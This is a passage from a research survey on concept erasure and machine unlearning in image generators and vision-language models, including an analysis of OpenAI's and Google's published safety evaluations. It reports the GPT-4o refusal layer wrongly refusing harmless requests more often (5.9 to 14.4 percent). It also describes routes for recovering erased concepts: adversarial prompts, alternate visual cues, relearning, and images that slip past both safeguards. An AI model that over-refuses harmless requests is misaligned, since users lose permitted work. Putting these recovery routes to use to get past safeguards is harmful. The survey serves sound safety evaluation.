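ScaleErasure and one version of LoCo intervene only while the model generates an image. They leave the weights intact, so they can't destroy a concept and don't count as concept erasure here. They are useful mainly as experiments on where a concept enters the image.

S-VARE, SACE, BLOCK and the fine-tuned version of LoCo change the model's weights. The table shows how they performed on Infinity when given prompts that could bring the erased concept back.

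| Method and model | Prompts | Measure | Unedited | Erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-VARE, 2B | I2P | Attack success (%) | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| S-VARE, 2B | MMA | Attack success (%) | 21.7 | 3.5 |
| S-VARE, 2B | Ring-A-Bell | Attack success (%) | 75.9 | 7.4 |
| SACE, 8B | I2P | Sensitive body parts | 282 | 71 |
| LoCo, fine-tuned, 8B | I2P | All body parts | 211 | 75 |
| BLOCK, 2B | Ring-A-Bell | Attack success (%) | 36.5 | 21.2 |
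| BLOCK, 8B | Ring-A-Bell | Attack success (%) | 56.3 | 19.8 |

Yang and colleagues also test with Ring-A-Bell. All of these tests use text prompts, and *Closing the Safety Gap* notes that no adversarial benchmark existed for coarse-to-fine generators. As with Stable Diffusion, good results on such prompts may be weak evidence of resistance to learned embeddings.

Completing a partial picture would be an especially informative test. Suppose the original model draws the first two maps of a church and the erased model draws the rest from a neutral prompt. S-VARE trains only on maps from harmless pictures, and its preservation loss trains the model to match the original on neutral prompts. SACE's loss doesn't cover the later maps. Neither objective trains the model to stop drawing the church, although training might have that effect anyway because the weights are shared. With BLOCK, the completion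 should be almost the same as the original model's, since a neutral prompt activates few of the redirected features and the image network hasn't changed.

As a second test, a researcher could run LoCo's tracing on an S-VARE model to see whether the concept's words still contribute to cross-attention in the same places as before. If they still contributed but the concept no longer appeared in the pictures, the edit would have left a residual signal and trained later layers not to respond to it. If the words no longer contributed, the researcher could supply the signal through a learned embedding instead and see whether the image network still responds.

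## Unlearning experiments on language and vision-language models

An image generator that shares its transformer with a language model, as Janus-Pro and Liquid do, may offer more ways to reach an erased concept. Depending on the system, a user might name Van Gogh, upload one of his paintings, or discuss his work for a while and then ask for a picture. Stable Diffusion has no equivalent of the conversation. Researchers have tested erased autoregressive generators almost entirely with text prompts, so the best evidence on the other routes comes from machine unlearning, which means training a model to forget something it has learned. These experiments used language models and vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Neither kind generates images, so the results are only indirect evidence about a transformer that produces both text and images.

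### Forgetting a person

In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that stops answering direct questions about someone can still identify them in other ways. They invented 60 people, each with 25 attributes, such as an address, and about 24 images, including faces, fingerprints and documents. They trained six open vision-language models on 10,050 questions and answers about these people, then tried to make each model forget one person or five. Their main comparison covers attempts to forget five people in Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

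The test has 81 questions per person, many of a kind that did not appear in the models' training. Attribute access questions give the person's name, face or fingerprint and ask for a fact about them. Identity access questions give a fact or a document and ask for the person. Identity reconstruction questions require combining several clues, such as a relationship and an attribute.

The most selective method was MMUnlearner (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It estimates how much each weight matters to the answers the model should forget and to those it should keep. It then trains the model against the answers to forget, changing only the weights that matter at least as much to them as to the answers to keep. Sun and colleagues applied it to the language model, to the vision encoder (the part that processes pictures), and to both. The table shows results for the language model alone. The "untrained"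 columns show results for the original Qwen3-VL, which could only guess because it had never encountered these people.

| Correct answers (%) | 4B, untrained | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, untrained | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute access | 10.48 | 98.57 | 44.76 | 8.10 | 98.57 | 14.29 |
| Identity access | 20.91 | 70.00 | 49.09 | 13.64 | 70.00 | 20.00 |
| Identity reconstruction | 24.44 | 71.11 | 75.56 | 28.89 | 71.11 | 33.33 |
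| Attribute access, other 55 people | 9.52 | 100.00 | 93.68 | 7.66 | 100.00 | 64.03 |

On the 4B model, unlearning more than halved attribute access but did not reduce reconstruction. Sun and colleagues see the same pattern on the 8B model, where reconstruction (33.33 percent) also exceeds attribute access (14.29 percent). But the 8B model's reconstruction score represents 15 correct answers to 45 questions about the five people, and the untrained 8B model gets 13 right (28.89 percent). Unlearning may therefore have removed nearly everything the 8B model had learned that helps with reconstruction, although it also removed much of what the model knew about the other 55 people.

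The 4B result is much stronger evidence that knowledge survived. However, some reconstruction questions ask for a relative of the target, whom the model may be supposed to remember. The model could have answered some of these questions from what it knew about the relative.

Huo and colleagues designed MMUnlearner to stop a model recognising someone in pictures while preserving its text-based knowledge of them, so it was not meant to erase the whole person. But the other six methods did no better on the 4B model. Five left attribute access at 80 percent or higher. The sixth, R2MU, reduced it to 12.38 percent but also reduced attribute access for the other 55 people to 9.09 percent.

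### Names, faces and fingerprints

Sun and colleagues conclude that no single pathway controls access to an identity. On the 2B model, editing the vision encoder reduced attribute access the most, while editing the language model reduced reconstruction the most. On the 8B model, it was the other way round. On both models, though, the best version for reducing reconstruction beat the next best by only one question out of 45. The difference is clearer on the 4B model, where reconstruction fell to 48.89 percent when they edited the vision encoder but stayed at 75.56 percent when they edited the language model or both parts.

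The vision encoder results are puzzling, however, because a third of the attribute questions give only the person's name and so shouldn't involve the vision encoder. If the edit had changed only the vision encoder, attribute access could not have fallen below about 32 percent. On the 8B model it fell to 19.52 percent, so the edit probably changed other weights. In Huo and colleagues' formula, the restriction on weights applies only to the training to forget, and the training to preserve other answers can change any weight. This might explain the result, but it makes it harder to tell which pathway each version tested.

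The way the models learned about these people also limits the finding. Sun and colleagues froze the vision encoder while teaching the 60 identities, so all the new knowledge about them went into the language model. Editing the vision encoder could block access to that knowledge but couldn't remove it. A model that learned a real person's face during its original training might store the information differently.

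Asking for the same fact in several ways is a better test of multiple access routes. On the 2B model after the language edit, prompting with the name recovered 24.64 percent of the facts the model had known before unlearning, prompting with the fingerprint 40.58 percent, and prompting with the face 55.07 percent. At least one of the three worked for 71.01 percent of these facts, so an auditor who tried only the name would have missed most of what remained accessible. On the 8B model, each route alone recovered less than 16 percent, but together they recovered 24.64 percent.

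Some of these recovered facts were probably guesses, because three attempts give a model more chances to be right. Across several models and versions of MMUnlearner, at least one route recovered a person's gender every time, but an ID number only 30.67 percent of the time. Many of the 60 people share a gender, but each ID number is unique, so recovering unique facts is better evidence that some information about the forgotten person survived unlearning.

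The results also depended on the direction of the question. After the language edit, the 8B model could retrieve only 4 percent of the tested facts when given the person, but it could still identify the person from 60 percent of the facts. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 could retrieve 20 percent of the facts when given the person, but could not identify the person from any of them. An equivalent test for an image generator would check whether "Van Gogh" still produces swirling brushwork and whether a description of the brushwork still leads the model to his name.

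### Text associations and visual recognition

In *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026) built a similar benchmark for copyright, with 20 invented characters and logos. The pictures vary in scene and medium, so a character may appear as a cartoon, an action figure or a T-shirt print. Each fact has two kinds of question. One names the character and asks for its main ability, and the other shows a picture of the character and asks the same thing. The team taught the concepts to two LLaVA models, then applied five unlearning methods to 5 percent of the training data.

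On the 7-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent removed 82.09 percent of the key terms from the answers, and a related method that penalizes changes to other answers (KL) removed 72.09 percent. Both methods worked much better on questions that named the concept than on questions that showed it. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the methods are "likely only severing textual associations" and leaving the visual concept in place.

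Kwon and colleagues go too far in extending this conclusion to all five methods. Two of them, gradient difference and DPO, showed almost no gap between text and pictures because they removed only 7.50 and 11.25 percent of the key terms. A model that still produces around 90 percent of the key terms is not refusing, so these results contradict their claim that the two methods taught the model a superficial refusal.

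To name the character's ability from a picture, the model must recognise the character and still know the fact. Unlearning therefore stopped the model from giving the fact in response to one kind of question, but didn't remove it from the model. We can't tell from the answer how much the model still knows about the character's appearance, because a hat or a colour scheme might be enough to identify the character.

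Huo and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they trained LLaVA-1.5 to forget people using only questions with pictures. On one benchmark, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on picture questions from 45.8 to 43.2 percent, but accuracy on text questions fell further, from 38.4 to 32.5 percent. MMUnlearner had the opposite effect, reducing accuracy more on picture questions, to 31.2 percent, than on text questions, to 34.2 percent. Unlearning therefore often cuts the text association first, but combining text and vision in one model doesn't make this inevitable.

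### One method for words and pixels

*Forget the Token and Pixel*, a 2025 paper in the Findings of the ACL (a language-technology conference), applies one unlearning method to both vision-language models and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Forget the Token and Pixel*, start from the damage that gradient ascent causes when it acts on a whole sentence or picture. A vision-language model trained to forget Donald Trump in this way may answer a question about his photograph with "The The The". Their method, FTTP, applies gradient ascent only to the words or image regions that contain the concept, and ordinary training to everything else:

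$$L = \sum_{i \in C} \log p_\theta(w_i \mid I, w_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{i \notin C} \log p_\theta(w_i \mid I, w_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the picture, $w_i$ is the $i$-th word of the answer and $C$ is the set of positions that name the concept. Minimising this loss makes the words at positions in $C$ less likely and the other words more likely. For Stable Diffusion, FTTP replaces the log-probabilities with noise-prediction errors and uses an image-segmentation model to find the concept's region.

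The method worked well on direct tests of both kinds of model. With Elon Musk as the concept, LLaVA 7B scored 94.7 for forgetting him in new pictures, compared with 64.0 under plain gradient ascent. In Stable Diffusion, FTTP and plain gradient ascent both scored 100 for forgetting him, but FTTP had an FID of 55.8 for other concepts, compared with 461.1 for gradient ascent. It needed only 23 updates and five training images.

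In Stable Diffusion, however, the basic method removed an object's colour and texture but left its shape. Li and colleagues suspect that training the background to stay the same also preserved the outline. When they enlarged the region for gradient ascent, the shape disappeared too. The vision-language models' answers showed no equivalent problem. FTTP may also be unsuitable for erasing a painter's style from an image generator, because a style fills the whole picture and leaves no separate background to protect.

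These results show that one training objective can suppress a concept in both text and images. LLaVA and Stable Diffusion don't share weights, so the experiments don't test whether suppressing a concept in one medium also suppresses it in the other. The main comparisons also include no recovery tests, so we don't know whether FTTP removes concepts or teaches the models to avoid them.

### What returns after retraining

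Research on text-only language models has a better way to tell whether fine-tuning recovers a concept or teaches it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain the model on some of them, and test it on the rest. If the facts are independent, the retraining can't teach the model the answers to the test questions, so any answers that return must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

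They define removal precisely. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights that the model learned and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In their example, the weights after unlearning should give no clue about whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

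Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods. One combined gradient ascent on the facts to be forgotten with ordinary training on other text, another scrambled the model's internal vectors for those facts, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. The facts included the years of historical events and facts from standard knowledge tests. The researchers used plain-text versions of the facts for unlearning, then retrained the model on 628 of them as multiple-choice questions and tested it on another 157. The recovery rate was the unlearned model's accuracy on this test divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in the original training, it was at least 88 percent for every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge.

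The recovery rate slightly exaggerates how much knowledge survived, because a model can guess some answers correctly. If each question has four options and the original model gets 80 percent right, a model with no knowledge would still get about 25 percent right, a recovery rate of 31 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would then mean that about 83 percent of the original model's advantage over guessing has returned.

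Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when researchers first teach the model the facts through fine-tuning. Both benchmarks with invented people and characters use this kind of fine-tuning. Unlearning might therefore remove a real celebrity or logo from a vision-language model less thoroughly than these benchmarks suggest.

The same design could work for image generators. A researcher could erase twenty company logos from Janus-Pro, retrain it on ten and test whether it can draw the other ten. Knowing one logo barely helps a model draw another, so the retraining would be unlikely to teach it those. Churches and chapels would be a poor choice because they look alike, and retraining on one could teach the model the other.

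Later studies differ on what kind of retraining restores forgotten knowledge. *BLUR* (2025) reports that relearning works better when the new training data overlaps more with the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that this comparison gave some datasets more training updates than others. When they gave each dataset the same number of updates and took its best result, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In one test, filler text such as "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much knowledge as passages on the forgotten subject.

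Researchers have proposed that when a model is retrained after unlearning, the form of the retraining sentences matters more than their topic. They made Llama 2 forget ten invented authors, then retrained it and tested whether it would again give their full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors. The second set restored more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. For example, when the model had unlearned the names through 50 updates of gradient ascent, the first set restored none, even though its questions contained those names, while the second set restored some after a few retraining updates.

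This looks like avoidance, since unlearning had apparently suppressed a way of answering that practice with similar questions restored. Rewriting the forgotten questions in varied forms before unlearning reduced the effect. Image generators might behave similarly, because researchers often erase concepts using prompts with a fixed template. Retraining on "a photo of a pear" might then restore the erased concept of churches better than retraining on pears with varied captions, which would be easy to test. Yoon and colleagues worked only with text, so applying their result to image generators is speculation.

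Studies in this field more often include a baseline that most diffusion studies lack, a model trained from the start without the data to be forgotten. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) summarises earlier work on vision models in which fine-tuning on the retained data alone restored forgotten knowledge for most unlearning methods but did not produce it in the baseline model. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained language models directly on the forgotten data. Its own method slowed relearning more than older methods did, but the baseline model learned the data even more slowly.

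### From recognising to drawing

Researchers usually test recognition and drawing separately. In the survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues, 2026), most benchmarks for vision-language models use question answering, while those for diffusion models use image generation. Failure to forget a concept in one task would imply failure in the other only if several things were true of the model.

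To generate an image of an unlearned concept, a model would have to retain the concept's appearance in some detail. Many of Sun and colleagues' questions are about details such as ID numbers, which have nothing to do with how a person looks. Even recognising a face or a style may need only a few distinctive features. A model could tell a Van Gogh from a Munch by colour and brushstroke direction without being able to produce either.

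The model would also have to use the same internal features to understand images and to generate them. Liquid's training results suggest some overlap, since training on more understanding examples improved generation and vice versa. But in Chameleon, learned tokens that let the model recognise a subject were nearly useless for generating it. Janus-Pro has separate image encoders for the two tasks.

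Finally, those features would still have to influence which visual tokens the model chooses. Erasure methods such as Obliviate train that choice directly, so they could remove the influence while leaving recognition intact. An erased model that still recognises Van Gogh's paintings may therefore be unable to generate images in his style. Conversely, a model that no longer names him when shown *Starry Night* might still imitate his style if the unlearning changed only its text answers.

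Even if none of these conditions holds, the unlearning results support the more modest prediction that erasure in an autoregressive generator should work more reliably on prompts like those used in training than on others. They repeatedly show that training a transformer to suppress certain answers can leave the same knowledge accessible through other questions, and erasure uses similar training on a similar network. The mixed results with reworded prompts in Janus-Pro, Emu3-Gen and Liquid also suggest this.

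Conversation could connect the two abilities even if they share no internal features. If a model can still describe Van Gogh's thick strokes and swirling skies, its description becomes part of the context for the next picture. The description could work fairly well for a style or a simple logo, but probably not for a face, which is hard to convey in words. However, the picture wouldn't show that the erased ability had survived, because a generator never trained on Van Gogh's paintings might do equally well with the same description. Sun and colleagues leave tests of conversations for future work.

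The most direct test would use two copies of Janus-Pro. A researcher would train one to stop drawing a logo and the other to stop recognising it, then test both copies on both tasks. If the second copy became worse at drawing the logo despite being trained only on text answers, the two abilities would probably depend on some of the same features. If its drawings didn't change, results from vision-language models would be a poor guide to what an image generator has unlearned.

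## What is known about closed image generators

Researchers could test erasure on Janus-Pro, Liquid and Infinity because anyone can download those models. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their image generators private, so outsiders know these systems only from the companies' documents, press reports and generated images. This evidence leaves considerable doubt about how the systems make images and whether the companies use concept erasure.

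### What the companies disclose about architecture

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), released with GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, describes the generator as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT", in contrast to DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier series of diffusion models. OpenAI's launch post from the same day, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), adds that the company trained its models on online images and text together, and that GPT-4o can use uploaded images and the earlier conversation. GPT-4o therefore seems closer to Liquid or Emu3.5 than to LlamaGen, which has a separate text encoder and accepts only text. Neither document specifies what kind of tokens the model predicts or what converts them into pixels.

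OpenAI has disclosed less about its later systems. When it launched ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, it called the system a "generalist model" and declined to say whether it was diffusion, autoregressive or hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the architecture. The 2025 statement may still be true of the current system, but OpenAI has published nothing that confirms it.

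Google's documents reveal even less about how its image generator works. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) states that the generator is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to that model's card for the architecture. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. But Gemini 3 Pro produces only text, so this description doesn't explain how the generator produces images.

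Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) also lists Gemini 3 Flash as the base model. It gives a limit of about 4,000 tokens for image output, so Google evidently counts images in tokens. This doesn't establish that the generator is purely autoregressive, because a hybrid can also produce tokens before a diffusion component renders them as an image.

### Inferring GPT-4o's design from its pictures

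*GPT-ImgEval* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to try to infer whether GPT-4o is a coarse-to-fine generator or a hybrid with a diffusion component at the end. The team generated 10,000 images with a generator of each kind, using the same prompts for both, and trained the classifier to tell the two sets apart. Because the prompts were the same, the classifier had to rely mainly on how the pictures looked, not on what they showed. It consistently labelled GPT-4o's images as diffusion.

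A classifier of this kind probably learns traces left by whichever network produced the pixels, such as fine noise or upsampling patterns. In a hybrid generator, that network is the diffusion component, so the result reveals little about the autoregressive planner and is compatible with OpenAI's description of GPT-4o as autoregressive.

It is also compatible with an autoregressive model that draws the whole picture and a diffusion stage that only sharpens or enlarges it. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o returned a sharp picture even when they asked it to return a blurry one unchanged, and they suspect a built-in enlargement step. In support, they write that NPR, a detector of enlargement artefacts, recognised 99 percent of GPT-4o's images, but the figure in their table is 78.25 percent.

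The classifier also had only two possible labels, neither of which was a token-by-token generator, so it would have assigned one of those two labels to such a model's images. The result would be more convincing if the classifier had correctly labelled images from other generators of known design, such as LlamaGen and BLIP3-o.

A more direct clue is one of OpenAI's own example images, which Yan and colleagues call an "easter egg". It contains a diagram that runs from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion stage to pixels. The diagram might be an illustration rather than a specification, but it would be an odd choice if the system contained no diffusion.

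The team's inference about how GPT-4o represents pictures is weaker. They argue that GPT-4o probably uses continuous vectors because it could not return a picture unchanged, which a model with a fixed codebook should have managed better. *VTBench* (Lin, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared how well various systems reconstruct pictures and found that continuous autoencoders tended to do better than visual tokens, which is the opposite of what the team's argument assumes. The table shows results for 100 film posters that GPT-4o had made. PSNR measures how closely the pixels match (higher is better), and the character error rate measures mistakes in the lettering (lower is better).

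| System | Image width (pixels) | PSNR | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (continuous) | 1,024 | 38.9 | 0.000 |
| Infinity (visual tokens, 32-bit) | 1,024 | 37.8 | 0.079 |
| LlamaGen (visual tokens) | 512 | 27.5 | 0.484 |
| Janus-Pro (visual tokens) | 384 | 25.3 | 0.663 |
| GPT-4o (asked to recreate the poster) | 1,024 | 17.8 | 0.018 |

GPT-4o reproduced the pixels least accurately of the five systems but made very few mistakes in the lettering, probably because the other systems only encoded and decoded each poster, while GPT-4o had to read the poster and generate a new one. Its low PSNR is therefore weak evidence about whether it uses a codebook.

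Lin and colleagues' abstract refers to GPT-4o's "potential AR nature", where AR means autoregressive. This doesn't contradict the classifier result, because it concerns the model that plans the picture, while the classifier result concerns the component that renders it. The paper describes GPT-4o's architecture as undisclosed but cites earlier suggestions that it combines the two.

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025) treat the hybrid theory as settled in *BLIP3o-NEXT*. They write that GPT-4o's autoregressive model produces discrete tokens and a diffusion model refines them, and they group Google's Gemini "Nano Banana" generator with the hybrids. They give no evidence for either claim, so their agreement adds little. An autoregressive planner followed by some kind of diffusion stage is still the most likely design for the GPT-4o generator of 2025. There isn't enough evidence to make a similar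 guess about Images 2.5 or Google's current models.

### What a hybrid would mean for carry-over

If GPT-4o is a hybrid, the relevance of the Stable Diffusion findings depends on how much of the image generation its diffusion component does. Two open hybrids that Chen and colleagues compare show how much this can vary.

Qwen-Image combines a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which mainly encodes text, with a 20-billion-parameter diffusion transformer, which does most of the generation. The experiments on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 would be the best guide to a system like this. Erasing a concept from the diffusion transformer could leave it in the text vectors, and methods of recovering the concept that depend on starting noise would be available again.

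BLIP3o-NEXT gives the autoregressive model a much larger role. That model writes each picture as 729 discrete tokens, and the diffusion component mostly works as a decoder. In one experiment, the team froze the diffusion component and trained the autoregressive model with reinforcement learning, and the system became better at including several requested objects in one picture. The autoregressive model evidently has a lot of control over which objects appear, so the erasure experiments on Janus-Pro and Liquid would be more relevant to erasing objects in such a system.

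Styles might behave differently, because the diffusion component supplies fine detail and may hold much of what the system has learned about brushwork. When BLIP3o-NEXT edits an image, the diffusion component receives both the autoregressive model's output and, directly, a detailed representation of the original image. Erasing a concept only from the autoregressive model wouldn't change that direct connection.

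If GPT-4o's diffusion stage only enlarges a finished picture, the results from token-by-token generators should apply with little adjustment. We therefore can't tell from the label "hybrid" alone which set of experiments to rely on.

### Do these systems use concept erasure?

None of the OpenAI or Google documents discussed here mentions concept erasure. OpenAI's 2025 addendum describes refusals by the chat model and blocking of prompts and outputs, with extra restrictions for minors. The 2026 card for Images 2.5 also describes filtering of the training data. Google's two image cards list dataset filtering, conditional pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, safety policies and product-level filters.

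This is only weak evidence that the companies don't use erasure, because some of the listed methods could have much the same effect. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model's weights and can teach it to avoid certain pictures. VCE, the erasure method tested on LlamaGen, was a form of preference training. Google DeepMind doesn't define conditional pre-training. In language-model research, the term usually means labelling training examples as wanted or unwanted so the finished model can be steered towards the wanted kind. If Google means the same thing, its models may learn both unwanted concepts and how to avoid them.

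Filtering the training data comes closer to removal, since a model can hardly learn to draw something that is absent from its training data. Google DeepMind reports filtering out material including pornography and violence, and OpenAI reports using safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive material. Neither company estimates how much got through. Filtering removed only part of the nudity from Stable Diffusion 2.0, so we can't assume that Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's models never learned the filtered concepts.

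Among specific kinds of concepts, the information is clearest for artists' styles. OpenAI acknowledges in the addendum that GPT-4o "can generate images that resemble the aesthetics of some artists' work" when the prompt names those artists. In response to artists' concerns, it added a refusal for requests for images in the style of a living artist. So the model had learned some of these styles, and nothing in the addendum suggests that OpenAI removed them.

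In 2026, OpenAI also described safeguards placed around a model, Images 2.0, this time to address biological risk. An expert judged that, in limited cases, the model's pictures were accurate enough to help a novice with dangerous biology. OpenAI wrote an image-specific safety policy and had a monitoring model apply it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs.

This approach suits a hosted service because users can't switch off the filters, as they could with the first Stable Diffusion, and the company can update a filter without retraining the generator or risking damage to its other abilities. Concept erasure is most useful when people can download the weights, which may be one reason these documents don't mention it.

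OpenAI allowed GPT-4o to depict adult public figures but let them opt out. An opt-out closely resembles a concept-erasure request, because it concerns one person and may arrive after training. OpenAI doesn't explain how it carries out opt-outs. A list of blocked names would be simpler than editing the weights each time, but would leave the model able to draw the person.

The distinction between safeguards and changes to the model is also less clear for GPT-4o than for Stable Diffusion. OpenAI attributes the chat model's refusals to its safety training, which changes weights. If the chat model and the image generator share a network, that training could slightly affect how the model draws. But the training is meant to stop the chat model from starting the image generator, so it gives us no reason to think the model has lost the ability to draw the refused content.

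### What the generator produces before blocking

The 2025 addendum mostly reports how well the whole system performed with at least some safeguards on. On prompts written by human testers, prompt and output blocking left 4.5 percent of results unsafe. Adding the chat model's refusals reduced this to 2.9 percent, but wrongly refused requests rose from 5.9 to 14.4 percent. A user who received one of those refusals might have thought that GPT-4o could not draw something harmless. The addendum gives no comparable rate with all safeguards off, so these figures don't show how often the generator itself would have produced forbidden pictures.

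The card for Images 2.0 does provide such a figure. OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that break its rules. An automated grader judged the images, and OpenAI then checked which of the violating ones its safeguards would have stopped. The card's table also covers thinking mode, in which the system reasons about a request and can search the web before generating an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
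|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images before blocking | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Flagged by the image safeguards | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Flagged by the prompt safeguards | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Flagged by either | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The percentages in the last four rows are shares of the violating images. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so none of the figures measures how often ordinary users get violating images.

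These 685 images are good evidence that the generator could still make some of the pictures OpenAI forbids. The prompt safeguards would have stopped 529 of them before the generator drew anything, so a refusal does not show that the ability is gone.

The total doesn't show whether the generator can draw a particular concept. The card has no breakdown by category, so the 685 images could include many violent scenes and almost no nudity, or the reverse. Many violations also depend on a combination, such as a real politician in an invented scandal. The generator may be allowed to draw the politician and the setting separately, so erasing either would be a clumsy way to prevent the combination.

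The other 78 percent of the images are just as hard to interpret. The generator may have learned to avoid the concept, or data filtering may have kept it from ever learning the concept. Some prompts may not have been clear requests for a forbidden picture. We can't distinguish these cases without the results for each prompt and concept.

The lower rate in thinking mode probably comes from a change in how the system handles requests. OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. According to the card, thinking mode adds reasoning and tools to image generation, so the underlying generator may well be the same in both modes. If so, the violation rate fell by about 70 percent without any loss of the ability to draw. OpenAI repeated prompts to collect more data for thinking mode, and 6,944 is not a whole multiple of 3,112, so some prompts may have counted more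 than others, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The card for Images 2.5 reports results in a different form. OpenAI tested two versions, called Sunburst and Flare, and retested Images 2.0 for comparison.

| Percent of adversarial prompts | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories, Images 2.0 | 75.2 | 23.1 | 1.64 |
| All categories, Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4 | 19.2 | 1.41 |
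| All categories, Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |
| Sexual content, Sunburst | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Violence and gore, Sunburst | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 |
| Hate, Sunburst | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 |
| Political content, Sunburst | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 |

The 21.9 percent blocked and the earlier 22.0 percent measure different things. In April, OpenAI counted violating images that the generator had produced. In September, it counted prompts that its safeguards had blocked, and some of those prompts may never have reached the generator. The column's full name in the card, "Unsafe Generation Blocked", makes the difference easy to miss.

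For example, the row for sexual content shows that Sunburst's safeguards blocked 89.1 percent of prompts. This figure doesn't show whether the generator could draw explicit pictures. It might have drawn them for nearly all of these prompts, or it might have drawn them poorly because OpenAI had filtered its training data. The safeguards could have blocked the same share in either case.

A high share of safe pictures is also ambiguous. The share was 83.1 percent for violence and gore, but OpenAI's 2025 rules generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional settings. If similar rules applied in this test, a "safe" picture could still have contained blood.

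The apparent safety improvements from Images 2.0 to Images 2.5 are also uncertain, because none of the differences shown in the rates of violating pictures was statistically significant. For sexual content, the rate was 2.07 percent with Images 2.0 and 0.52 percent with Sunburst. These rates would match four violating pictures and one, respectively, from a set of 193 prompts.

The April card reports what the generator produced before blocking, without a breakdown by category. The September card gives results by category, but none from before blocking. Google's two image cards give neither pre-blocking rates nor rates by category. The base model card for Gemini 3 Pro includes some safety results, but they are for text answers.

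### What testing through an interface can show

A user of a closed system sees only the combined effect of the generator and its safeguards. Let $g$ be the share of attempts in which the generator would produce a forbidden picture, and $r$ the share of those pictures that the safeguards would stop. The share that reaches the user is

$$s = g\,(1 - r)$$

In the tests of Images 2.0, $s$ was 0.87 percent in standard mode (27 of 3,112) and 0.84 percent in thinking mode (58 of 6,944). An outside tester who counted only the forbidden pictures shown would have found the two modes almost identical, although the rate before blocking was more than three times as high in standard mode. A generator with no safeguards that produced such pictures 0.87 percent of the time would have given the same result as standard mode.

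A tester can also count refusals, but these are hard to interpret because a prompt filter can reject a request whether or not the generator could have fulfilled it. The table shows how different causes can look similar to the user.

| Why the concept does not appear | What the user may see | Can the generator still draw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering kept it out of training | A different or poor picture | Probably not |
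| Erasure destroyed it | A different or poor picture | No |
| Training taught the generator to avoid it | A different picture | Yes |
| A reasoning step rewrote the request | A different picture | The picture gives no information |
| A prompt filter blocked the request | A refusal | The refusal gives no information |
| An output filter blocked the picture | A refusal or an error | Probably, unless the filter made a mistake |

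Outside tests are much better at showing that a concept is present than that it is absent. If GPT-4o paints a village in Van Gogh's style when asked, it can paint in that style. The refusal described in the addendum covers only living artists, so it shouldn't prevent this test. A refusal to imitate a living painter reflects OpenAI's policy and doesn't show whether the model is able to do so.

Observers can easily mistake a policy for a property of the model. According to OpenAI's addendum, GPT-4o was allowed to depict adult public figures and could generate photorealistic children, unless it was editing a photograph of a real-looking child. Yan and colleagues described broader restrictions in 2025, writing that GPT-4o strictly avoids generating children and recognisable faces.

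An outside tester also can't compare the system with an unedited original. If OpenAI erased a concept before release, users would never see the earlier version. Comparing two products, such as Images 2.0 and 2.5, doesn't solve this, because the training data, the generator and the safeguards may all have changed between them.

Tests that use learned embeddings, residual directions, fine-tuning or likelihood comparisons need access to the model itself, which ordinary users don't have. OpenAI and Google could run these tests on their own generators, but they report none in these documents. Users can upload pictures and hold conversations, but these pass through the same safeguards as any other request.
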